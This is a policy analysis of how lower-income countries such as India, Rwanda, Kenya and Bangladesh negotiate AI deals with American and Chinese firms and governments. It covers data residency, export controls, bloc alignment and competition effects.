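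The comparison is most useful as a warning about know-how. Aramco, now a state company, scores its suppliers on how much they train Saudis, pay Saudi salaries and do research in the kingdom. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring AI deals in a similar way, with general skills counted separately from skill with one company's tools. Nvidia's NeMo software for building models, for example, is open source, but using it in a finished product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a country with 1,000 chips would pay $4.5 million a year to keep using the software its engineers had learned on.

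### Claude on Indian servers

Data residency, the requirement to keep data inside a country, is the form of sovereignty that companies most often sell. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would soon run inside India through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using many developers' models. NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* reports Anthropic's statement that many of its most promising public projects there involve personal data that cannot leave the country. Republic World's *Anthropic to Bring AI Processing to India, Announces New Partnerships* lists Axis Bank and the National Payments Corporation of India among existing users. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India.

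When an employee asks Claude to summarise a loan file, the bank's software sends the text to an internet address, or endpoint, that AWS runs for India. A computer in India runs the model on the text and returns the summary. The bank has to choose this endpoint. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* also describes global endpoints, which have better availability but don't guarantee where the processing happens.

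With local processing, the loan file does not pass through a third country, foreign police cannot seize the machine holding it, and Indian courts can reach that machine more easily. AWS also supplies records of who used the model, which help the bank satisfy its regulator. These benefits are substantial for a hospital or bank that could not legally use Claude before.

The contract determines whether a company may train on the data, wherever the data is processed. Processing it in India does not give India the model, and an American order could still stop the service, as one did for two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

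Customers who keep their data in the country may also have to accept a weaker model. AWS announced on 18 August that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, would run entirely in India (*Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India*, 2026). According to eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India*, this did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family, and requests to Sol could go abroad. A bank that uses Bedrock can now switch between Anthropic and OpenAI models without sending data out of India, but it would lose both if it lost access to AWS.

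### What American law can still reach

Microsoft once refused to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. In 2018, shortly before the Supreme Court was due to decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that an American provider served with a warrant must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. If served with a warrant, AWS would therefore have to hand over data it controlled in Mumbai.

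The Act does not let American officials browse Indian bank records. To get the contents of communications with such a warrant, investigators must show a court probable cause to believe that the communications contain evidence of a crime. Other American laws, with different safeguards, govern surveillance for foreign intelligence.

Much depends on the meaning of "control", which the Act does not define, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* adds that American courts consider who can get the data in practice, not only which company formally holds it. Putting the servers in an Indian subsidiary's name would probably not be enough to keep the data outside the Act's reach.

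A bank could encrypt its files and keep the keys itself, an approach described by SCC Online, an Indian legal publisher. AWS could then hand over only unreadable files. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model cannot summarise encrypted text. Some chips can hide the text from the company running the machine while they process it. A contract can also require AWS to delete each request immediately, so that it has no copy to hand over.

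The table compares Claude on AWS's Indian servers with an open-weight model that a bank runs itself.

| Event | Claude on AWS in India | Open-weight model on the bank's servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank processes a customer's file | The text stays in India if the bank uses the Indian endpoint | The text stays with the bank |
| An American court issues a warrant | AWS must hand over any data it controls | The warrant has little reach unless the bank is itself subject to American courts |
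| Washington orders the service to stop | The bank loses the model | The bank keeps the model but may lose updates |
| The developer retires the model | The bank must switch | The bank can go on using it |
| A much better closed model appears | The bank may get it, perhaps after a delay | The bank cannot run it |

Local ownership of a data centre can matter less than who can access its data. Tata will own the HyperVault buildings, but OpenAI will presumably control the data on the computers it uses there, so an American warrant could reach that data. Meta owns 30% of REIL, but if only REIL's staff can open customers' files, Meta probably does not control them. A venture with an American shareholder may therefore protect data from American warrants better than an Indian-owned building with an American tenant.

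### Rwanda's agreements

Rwanda has two AI programmes that raise the same questions, although neither is a joint venture between companies. One is a three-year memorandum between Anthropic and the Rwandan government. The other, Horizon 1000, is a partnership between OpenAI and a charity, the Gates Foundation. They have committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to reach 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said the programme would create tools to help more than 60,000 community health workers make decisions, Medical Device Network reports.

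The partners describe both programmes as supporting local control. Anthropic says it wants teachers, health workers and officials to use AI "safely and independently", and promises "local autonomy" over how Rwanda introduces it. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation uses the phrase "strong country ownership" in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. OpenAI says it will support African leaders and medical experts. In these statements, the partners do not explain where patients' data will be processed, who will own adapted models or who will pay when the programmes end.

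Anthropic's list of places that offer regional processing includes India, Japan and Australia but no African country. Unless Rwanda has a special arrangement, its requests to Claude presumably go abroad. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, raises the same concern about Horizon 1000, because OpenAI's standard service processes requests in the United States by default. Rwanda has some legal leverage because its 2021 data-protection law requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless the regulator authorises storage elsewhere.

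ICTworks notes that OpenAI's standard business terms do not guarantee that customers keep the models they adapt, so Rwanda's health ministry could lose a model fine-tuned on its clinics' records. Rwanda could ask the programme to use one of OpenAI's open-weight models instead and leave the finished version in Kigali.

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI's $50 million AI health programme in Africa comes to $50,000 per clinic, and ICTworks asks who will pay the bill in 2029. The question matters more now because the programme began about a year after the Trump administration shut down the American aid agency USAID, as Adegoke (2026) notes in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*.

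The cost of tokens depends heavily on the model. Suppose 60,000 health workers each ask 20 questions a day for 300 days a year, and each question uses 3,000 tokens. That makes about 1.1 trillion tokens a year. They would cost about $76,000 at $0.07 per million, the price of a basic model in late 2024, and $5.4 million at $5 per million, a plausible price for a much stronger model. Rwanda could easily afford the first bill, though phones, training and technical support would cost far more than the tokens. Before the pilot ends, the partners should test whether a cheap model is good enough.

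Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, objects that the Anthropic agreement is more about adoption than local capacity. Alayande told Harris (2026) that training government programmers on Claude ties them to one supplier (*Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?*). Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, considers the agreement a positive step that could widen access to health and education, but says Rwanda must make sure Anthropic doesn't misuse the country's data.

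Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government*, argues that Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic creates a binding dependence even though the agreement itself is non-binding. The terms remain private, nobody outside the two parties had to review them, and Sofi asks what would happen if Anthropic raised its prices or retired a model. Calling Anthropic the government's "backbone" a month after the signing was premature, since Sofi gives no evidence that any service yet relied on Claude. Sofi also accepts that Rwanda is deliberately betting on attracting technology companies early. WeeTracker's *Rwanda Signs Landmark AI Deal With Anthropic, Betting Big On Tech Leapfrog* reports that, besides Anthropic and OpenAI, Rwandan officials have held talks with Cisco and the data firm Amini about computing and digital sovereignty.

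Rwanda also needs to know whether the tools work. The World Bank describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on medical practice in rich countries. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits or assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over a decade, and no full audit from sub-Saharan Africa. They work in AI auditing and would benefit from more of it, but their proposal that funders require audits is sensible. The Gates Foundation could make an audit a condition of its funding.

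### What Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt are aiming for

Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt have all written some form of sovereignty into their AI plans. Nigeria's draft national strategy of August 2024 calls for affordable computing power inside the country and data that reflects Nigerian life. The government has since backed N-ATLaS, a model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Its developers built it on one of Meta's Llama models, so Nigeria gained a model it can keep and adapt without paying to train one from scratch.

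Kenya published a draft AI strategy in January 2025 and adopted the final version that March. It aims for local data centres, stronger control of national data and models made for Kenyan needs. Egypt's second strategy, also from January 2025, goes further, with plans for a national foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) and 30,000 AI specialists by 2030. Both countries still expect to work with foreign companies, so they are aiming more for control than for self-sufficiency.

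Officials also need the skill to write and check such plans. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) reports that South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, published a draft AI policy in April 2026 with academic references that an AI model had invented.

Kenya has had some success in using its law to control foreign access to its health data. An early draft of the $1.6 billion health agreement it signed with the United States in December 2025 would have given American agencies access to its national health database under American law. ICTworks reports that, after protests, the two governments changed the text so that Kenyan law prevails. Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions, but the Court of Appeal temporarily lifted the suspension ahead of a final ruling due in October 2026. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia rejected similar data agreements, and none of the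 four countries needed its own data centre to resist the terms.

### Alternatives to relying on one partner

Open-weight models give a country the most control for the least money. The standard version of one such model, Microsoft's Phi-4, is too large to run on a $40 smartphone, although ICTworks suggests that health workers could use it that way. It has about 14 billion weights and needs about 7 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, far more than such a phone has. A much smaller model might fit, or a clinic could run a larger one on a shared computer.

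Open models can also create dependence. Their developers decide whether to publish the next version, and Brookings warns that African safety researchers may depend on whoever shares the models. iAfrica reports that several open-source African projects receive grants from Meta and run on Google's cloud. If that support ended, such a project would keep its model but might struggle to improve it.

Countries could also share computing power. African governments announced a $60 billion AI fund in Kigali in April 2025, though nobody has published a full list of the pledges. The fund's largest hardware item is 12,000 Nvidia chips for five countries. These might draw about 20 megawatts, roughly 2% of the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana. That is enough to run models for many public services but far too little to train a frontier model. Countries without their own machines would also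 need guaranteed access to shared ones, or they would depend on their neighbours instead.

Using several suppliers is easier to arrange, but they should not all depend on the same layers that might fail. Using Claude on AWS alongside an open-weight model at a local university would be safer than using two American models on AWS, because losing access to AWS would cut off both. ICTworks proposes that twenty countries buy AI services together and put the same rules on data and exit in every contract. Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute replies that coordination is very costly, so each government has a reason to make its own deal. It would be more realistic for a smaller group to start with one shared contract for clinics.

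The World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that countries first adopt and adapt existing tools, and only later "advance", or try to extend the frontier. Even adoption is still limited. In April 2025 only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with nearly 25% in high-income countries, and more than two-thirds of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack dependable internet. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda has published a national AI strategy.

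For adaptation, the World Bank recommends building on open models, as Southeast Asia's SEA-LION and Latin America's Latam-GPT do. It also mentions a few models built from scratch for local languages, such as India's Sarvam and Africa's InkubaLM. This approach is affordable and gives people useful services early. But a country may become dependent at the first stage, before it has the skills to adapt anything, so the first contract should include exit terms.

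## Alignment with great-power blocs

Bloc alignment means tying a country's technology, rules or diplomacy to the United States or China and their partners. A single purchase doesn't do that. If a Kenyan bank uses Claude this year and is free to use DeepSeek next year, Kenya is no more aligned than before. Good exit terms let a country leave an American supplier, but they don't guarantee that it can switch to a Chinese one, because its engineers may know only American software or the US government may object.

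### How a deal can tie a country to a bloc

A commercial deal can align a country with a great-power bloc in four ways, of which technical lock-in is the least political. Software written for Nvidia's chips often needs rewriting before it runs on Huawei's, so a country may stay with one side simply because switching is expensive.

The US government may attach conditions to an export licence, letting a company ship chips only if the buyer guards them, reports on its customers or keeps Chinese firms out. A supplier or its government can also demand that the partner remove a rival's equipment before the deal goes ahead. A government may also act on diplomatic expectations that no contract contains, for example by passing over a Chinese bidder because it thinks the other side expects it to.

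| Route | What holds the country in place | What would release it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical lock-in | The cost of rewriting software and retraining staff | Time and money, or software that runs on several companies' chips |
| Licence with conditions | Fear of losing the next shipment | Another source of chips, or a change in the exporter's rules |
| Removal of a rival's equipment | The contract, and the cost of buying the equipment again | A new agreement and a new purchase |
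| Diplomatic expectation | The government's belief about what the other side wants | A change of mind, or of government, on either side |

Diplomatic expectation is the hardest to prove, since a government that avoids Huawei to please Washington will usually give another reason.

### American chip rules

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most others, including India and Kenya, would each have been limited to roughly 50,000 leading chips through 2027. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with America's could have doubled its cap to about 100,000.

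The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to *An Open Door*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, formally repealed it only on 19 November 2026, through a new rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

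The new rule has no worldwide caps. According to BIS (2026), it is mainly meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting American chips in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered customers more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, a small data centre by current standards.

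A Kenyan operator that wanted a large Chinese company as a tenant would need permission from the US government. It may need permission even to start using chips it already has for such a customer (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The exporter must also find out whether the operator checks its customers for Chinese ownership. If the operator won't answer, the exporter has to assume the worst, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

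The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None is a lower-income country, but the department can add others. It will consider how well each country controls its own exports and works with American enforcers, and may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion (Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*).

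Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the shipment, which could affect how companies design joint ventures. A venture in Jakarta that was 70% locally owned, as REIL is in India, would presumably need a licence, whereas a data centre that Microsoft owned there would not. A host government that insists on local control could therefore wait longer for chips.

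Governments can also negotiate access directly. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, a high-income country (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Few lower-income countries could place an order that large.

### Export packages and Pax Silica

The United States also promotes its AI abroad through the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, wants the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration.

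The agency received 78 applications by July 2026. In November the Commerce Department selected 33 groups led by 19 companies. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence" (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). Members can get faster export licences and federal finance. The scheme is meant to win buyers who might otherwise choose Chinese companies such as Huawei (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*).

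A ministry that buys the full package risks lock-in at every layer. Since 30 November, groups can also apply with only the layers a particular customer needs, which would suit a country that wants American chips but prefers to choose its own model. It is unclear how much the programme will change. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals companies would have made anyway.

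Pax Silica, an American-led group, covers supply chains from minerals to data centres. Its founding declaration of December 2025 is non-binding, and its official documents never mention China, according to Free Press Journal's *What Is Pax Silica?* (2026). But they include a pledge to reduce "coercive dependencies", which most observers take to mean China's hold on rare-earth minerals. Members also plan to pursue new joint ventures (The Indian Express, *India enters Pax Silica*).

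Washington initially left India out of Pax Silica. According to Rai's *How Pax Silica can help India realise its semiconductor goals*, the early members already had strengths in chips, AI infrastructure or minerals, whereas India's attraction was its future demand and the size of its market. India signed on 20 February 2026, the same month the United States removed an additional 25% tariff on Indian goods. Jacob Helberg, who leads the initiative, said at the ceremony that the signatories were saying "no to weaponised dependency" (Singal, 2026, *Pax Silica membership positions India at the heart*). Four months later, the June directive cut Indian users off from Anthropic's newest models.

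On 15 November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats AI supply chains as a shared security concern. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that it bans no suppliers and gives members no automatic access to controlled technology. Membership evidently doesn't exempt a country from American controls either, since Singapore also signed and the United States announced within about a day that advanced chips for Singapore would need a licence.

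### Bangladesh's trade agreement

Bangladesh, a lower-middle-income country, accepted much more specific obligations when it signed a trade agreement with the United States on 9 February 2026. Under the *Bangladesh - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), it must:

- adopt a restriction that complements an American one, after consultations and in accordance with its own laws, if Washington considers the measure relevant to American security
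- harmonise its export controls on sensitive technology with America's, and stop its companies from supplying what American companies may not
- help restrict dealings that would break American sanctions or export controls if an American carried them out, as far as its domestic law permits

The United States may end its trade deal with Bangladesh and restore its tariffs if Bangladesh signs a new digital trade agreement that endangers "essential U.S. interests". It may do the same if Bangladesh signs a trade agreement with a "non-market country", a label Washington uses for China, that undermines the American deal. The deal also bars Bangladesh from making American companies hand over technology as a condition of doing business, except in government purchases.

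None of this forbids a ministry in Dhaka from running a Chinese open-weight model, but a data centre full of Huawei's Ascend AI chips could cause a dispute under the agreement. In May 2025 the US export bureau warned that companies using these chips risked breaking American rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology.

The Bangladeshi research network SANEM (2026) concluded that the agreement moves Bangladesh from trade negotiation into "a broad regulatory alignment framework". Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh must comply with 131 conditions, US with only 6* counted each side's obligations. The count gives trivial and important conditions equal weight, but such a wide gap is hard to dismiss.

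By September the agreement was still not in force, and American courts had twice struck down the legal basis for the tariffs it was meant to avoid. Yet Bangladesh kept buying American gas, aircraft and grain. Mohammad Abdur Razzaque, who chairs a Bangladeshi research group, described the purchases as a way to signal political alignment (IANS's *Bangladesh locked in ‘US shopping spree’ despite court’s ruling against tariffs*). Diplomatic expectation led the government to keep promises that did not yet bind it.

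Cambodia, another lower-middle-income country, and Malaysia, an upper-middle-income one, have also agreed to match American security restrictions on imports when asked, according to JD Supra's *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries*. But Pakistan and Sri Lanka were still negotiating in September and had not accepted Bangladesh's terms (IANS's *Erstwhile Yunus govt under fire for rushing into bad trade deal*). Bangladesh's interim government signed three days before an election, so haste may partly explain the terms it accepted.

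### OpenAI for Countries

AI companies sometimes present their deals as a choice between blocs. OpenAI (2025) launched its OpenAI for Countries programme for governments that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails". It offered them data centres, a customised ChatGPT and a start-up fund combining local money with its own, all "in coordination with the US government".

In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*) that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. Axios also reported that OpenAI would work with the US government to decide where it could deploy its technology. A host country could therefore still need US government approval after agreeing terms with OpenAI.

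OpenAI's first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a high-income federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using it "to amass control", so the partnership was easy to criticise. A defender could reply, perhaps correctly, that the UAE would otherwise have bought Chinese technology and that a local data centre doesn't oblige OpenAI to help with surveillance, but neither point makes the UAE democratic.

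Some American critics of China objected on security grounds instead. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, answered that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). He was defending American interests rather than democracy. In practice, "democratic AI" seems to mean AI from American companies, and a lower-income country's political record may matter less than how close its ties to China are.

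### What China offers

China's most accessible offer is its open-weight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the online-shopping and cloud company behind Qwen, have released many models under licences that let anyone use, change and sell them without paying a fee. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built its Sunflower models for Ugandan languages on Qwen without needing a contract with Alibaba. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme also chose Qwen as the basis for a new version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, after using American models for earlier versions.

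Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek usage was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, with about 18% of the market in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Microsoft sells competing services and has an interest in alarming the US government, but the figures are plausible because DeepSeek's chatbot is free. India supplied about 16% of the DeepSeek app's early downloads in January 2025, more than any other country, according to the analytics firm Appfigures, though downloads made out of curiosity are weak evidence of lasting use.

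Chinese companies also build infrastructure. Huawei opened a cloud region in Cairo in 2024, and Alibaba added data centres in Malaysia and the Philippines in 2025. In 2019 Kenya agreed to have Huawei build a data centre and related systems at Konza, the planned technology city, for 17.5 billion shillings (then about $170 million), using a concessional Chinese loan. Such loans normally require that the main contractor be Chinese and that at least half of purchases come from China.

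Kenya owns the data centre under the Konza deal, whereas Microsoft and G42 would have owned theirs. But Kenya must repay the loan even if the machines go unused, so it carries much the same risk as it would have under the offtake guarantee it later refused. The deal hasn't kept American companies away, as Amazon's memorandum with Konza shows.

Alibaba's partnership with Paytm, an Indian payments company, is a closer Chinese counterpart to Meta's partnership with Reliance, although it predates the current AI boom. In 2015 Alibaba and its financial affiliate, Ant, bought about 40% of Paytm's parent company, and Ant's engineers helped Paytm build systems for managing payments and detecting fraud. Paytm's founder continued to run the company.

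The Chinese shareholding later became a political burden. In April 2020 India began requiring government approval for investments from countries with which it shares a land border. In 2022 India's central bank told Paytm to comply with that rule before it could get a licence for part of its business. Alibaba sold its last shares in 2023 and Ant sold its last in August 2025. The central bank gave preliminary approval for the licence about a week later. Paytm kept its software and its staff's skills, so the separation left it better off than a firm that rented its technology would have been.

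China also wants a larger role in setting rules for AI. In 2024 it sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, then announced an action plan to carry it out. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. It appeals to poorer countries because it would give them a say in AI governance, which they seldom get in groups of rich democracies. They could join without giving up American suppliers, though China might later expect their support in disputes with the United States.

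CSIS warns that Chinese systems can bring surveillance and long-term dependence on Chinese technology and workers. DeepSeek's hosted service stores users' data in China, where the law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. A country can avoid this by running the weights itself, but the model may still give evasive answers about Taiwan. By CSIS's count, only two of 22 models that Chinese labs developed in 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, so China may struggle to supply many chips abroad.

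### G42's choice

G42, the Abu Dhabi company that later joined Microsoft's Kenyan project, had to choose between the blocs. It used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials worried that it could pass advanced technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The following month the chairman of a congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on the company.

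G42's investment fund sold its Chinese holdings, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the companies gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about security. The demand that G42 remove Chinese equipment is unusually well documented. It came mainly from the US government, and Microsoft's investment was part of the reward for complying.

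G42 gained a lot by aligning with the United States, including a role in OpenAI's first data-centre project abroad. The UAE itself gave up less and still dealt with both sides. It joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, in January 2024, and its telephone companies kept their Huawei networks. Despite G42's alignment, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in transactions involving only approved entities.

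### Joining one bloc or dealing with both

Supporters of joining a bloc argue that an aligned country may get chips and new models sooner, cheaper loans, and help defending its networks. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, adds a moral argument. It calls for democracies, including India, to pool their resources because the countries that host AI infrastructure will shape how people use it.

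A financial model of data centres in ten countries suggests that construction speed matters more to investors than alignment does. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. India ranks fifth of the ten countries and would rise to second if it built a year faster. The British-founded operator Colt took six years to open a data centre in Mumbai after buying the land, while OpenAI powered up the first phase of a larger one in Texas in 13 months. Quicker permits might attract more investment to India than signing another declaration would.

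The case for dealing with both blocs is that it gives a country bargaining power, and insurance if one bloc cuts it off. Suppose a deal with an American developer creates $100 million of value a year, and the host and the developer split equally whatever the deal adds beyond what they could get without it. The developer has no alternative. If the host promises never to use Chinese suppliers, it has no alternative either and gets $50 million. If it keeps a Chinese alternative worth $30 million, it gets that $30 million plus half of the remaining $70 million, or $65 million.

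The risk of keeping a Chinese alternative open is that Washington blocks the deal, leaving the host with only that alternative. If the alternative is worth *a* million dollars, keeping it open benefits the host on average as long as the chance of a block is below *a*/(100 − *a*).

| Value of the Chinese alternative | Host's gain if it promises exclusivity | Host's gain if it keeps both | Host's gain if Washington refuses | Highest risk of refusal worth taking |
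| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $50 million | $55 million | $10 million | 11% |
| $30 million | $50 million | $65 million | $30 million | 43% |
| $50 million | $50 million | $75 million | $50 million | Any |

Critics of this strategy argue that small states may not be allowed to follow it. The table partly supports them, because a country with a poor alternative gains little by keeping that alternative and loses a lot if Washington objects. G42 had to choose even though it had plenty of money. Bangladesh accepted restrictions that larger economies might have resisted.

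Governments can enforce exclusivity more easily for chips than for software. American officials can control who receives Nvidia's chips, but it is harder for them to find out which open-weight model a Rwandan clinic runs on those chips. A small country could therefore accept American conditions on chips, keep a Chinese model as a fallback and refuse to make any commitments about software. Kenya's dealings with Huawei and Amazon at Konza suggest that both blocs tolerate some overlap, at least while the sums are modest.

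### India as a test

India has moved closer to the United States on AI, but its break with Chinese technology began earlier and for separate reasons. After a deadly border clash with China in June 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and it later left Huawei out of its 5G trials. Alibaba closed its Mumbai data centres in 2024. These decisions preceded Indian partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the partnerships can't explain them.

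India also hasn't excluded China completely. In January 2025 its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. That same month the finance ministry told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices. India remains in BRICS, and in September 2026 it still faced possible American penalties for buying Russian oil.

The benefits of alignment have been mixed so far. The new licence requirement applies to Singapore but not to India, though nobody has shown that Pax Silica was the reason. Membership did not get Indian organisations quick access to Mythos 5 after the June directive. It may also cause difficulties at home, because India protects its technology firms with subsidies and import rules that could conflict with the group's preference for open markets (Hindustan Times' *An explainer on Pax Silica, which gets India and boxes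 out China* (2026)).

On this evidence, India leans towards the American bloc but can still disagree with it. Its greatest risk is probably getting locked in to American technology, since TCS and Infosys are training thousands of people on American models. India's independence would face a harder test if the US government offered it Mythos 5 on condition that Indian ministries stop running Chinese open-weight models. India could reasonably refuse, but Rwanda would find it much harder to refuse a similar offer.

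## Effects on people outside the deal

A deal that is fair to both partners can still harm people who never agreed to it. A rival company may lose customers, a government may use the technology against its opponents, and criminals may steal a model and use it to attack people in a third country.

### Does a venture strengthen one firm at home?

Developers have chosen very large partners in India. Meta formed its joint venture, REIL, with Reliance. OpenAI began its sovereign AI programme for India with the Tata group, Axios (2026) reported. Reliance is worth about $200 billion, and only Tata is worth more, according to The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet* (2026).

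The argument that such deals concentrate economic power has four premises:

1. The local partner is already one of the country's strongest firms.
2. The deal gives it something its rivals cannot get on similar terms.
3. The advantage lasts.
4. Customers, workers or start-ups are worse off as a result.

So far, Indian rivals can usually get access to similar AI models. Infosys has its own agreement with Anthropic, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Phone companies and developers have competed to give away AI subscriptions, and Business Today's *From free for a year to card on file* (2026) called India the world's most competitive market for such offers.

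The Competition Commission of India once declined to act against exclusive agreements by the taxi apps Ola and Uber because drivers and passengers could use several apps. NLIU's *Material Influence in the Age of AI* (2026), an article from an Indian law school, applies this reasoning to Airtel's free Perplexity subscriptions. It argues that there is little risk of rivals being shut out while ChatGPT and Gemini remain widely available.

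Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is more worrying, because all but small companies need Meta's permission to sell access to the model online. Meta owns shares in REIL, so it has some reason to refuse a company that might take REIL's customers. It might still give permission for a fee, but a regulator should find out whether Meta has promised REIL exclusivity.

The Competition Commission of India's *Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, published in October 2025, warns that exclusive partnerships can cut competitors off from essential resources. Even a non-exclusive partnership can lock customers in if switching is expensive. The study is mainly about global technology companies, but its survey also bears on Indian conglomerates. Among AI start-ups, 68% named the availability of data as a barrier to entry, the most common answer, whereas a group like Reliance, with telecoms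 and retail businesses, has plenty of data.

Companies that use AI were more optimistic. In the same survey, 62% said AI had made their industry easier to enter, and 55% thought it reduced market concentration. The survey recorded only opinions, and the two groups have different interests, since the start-ups compete with large AI suppliers and the users buy from them.

The Commission might not review such deals before they take effect. Companies need its approval for deals worth more than 20 billion rupees (about $210 million), according to The Indian Express' *Knowledge Nugget*. REIL's capital was less than half that amount, although the size of the companies involved can also trigger a review. The Commission doesn't appear to have ruled on REIL.

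Abhineet Nayyar of the non-profit IT for Change criticises the Commission for planning to act only after harm occurs. A 2024 draft law would set rules for dominant digital firms in advance, but it has stalled. In *Making AI atmanirbhar in India*, Gupta and Jindal reply that penalising companies for their size, without evidence of harm, could deter the investment and partnerships that Indian AI firms need. Gupta works for a consultancy whose clients might prefer lighter rules, but the risk is real in a market that is still changing quickly.

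African competition authorities have so far focused more on foreign platforms than on local partners. Nigeria's authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024, partly for treating Nigerians' data less favourably than other users' data. There seems to be no African ruling yet on whether an AI deal gave a local partner too much power.

Defenders of these deals also argue that only large firms can pay for them. Reliance plans to invest $110 billion in AI over seven years, and Adani, another Indian conglomerate, plans to invest $100 billion, according to Telecomlive's *Reliance announces $110 bn AI push; TCS seals deal with OpenAI* (2026). No start-up could build data centres on that scale. But REIL's initial capital was less than a thousandth of Reliance's planned investment. The cost of data centres is a good reason to let a conglomerate build them, but it doesn't justify giving it exclusive rights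 to a model.

A government could let Reliance build but require it to rent computing power to competitors on equal terms. India has done something similar with payments. According to the World Bank, any private company can build services on UPI, the government-provided payment system, which handles about 70% of the country's digital payments by volume.

### When governments and AI firms get too close

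A government is less likely to impose such conditions on a firm it has close ties to. The World Bank's 2026 report describes how officials in Indonesia, an upper-middle-income country, rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre to favour a subsidiary of a large telecoms group in exchange for kickbacks. The state lost an estimated 140.8 billion rupiah (more than $8 million), though the authorities held the officials to account.

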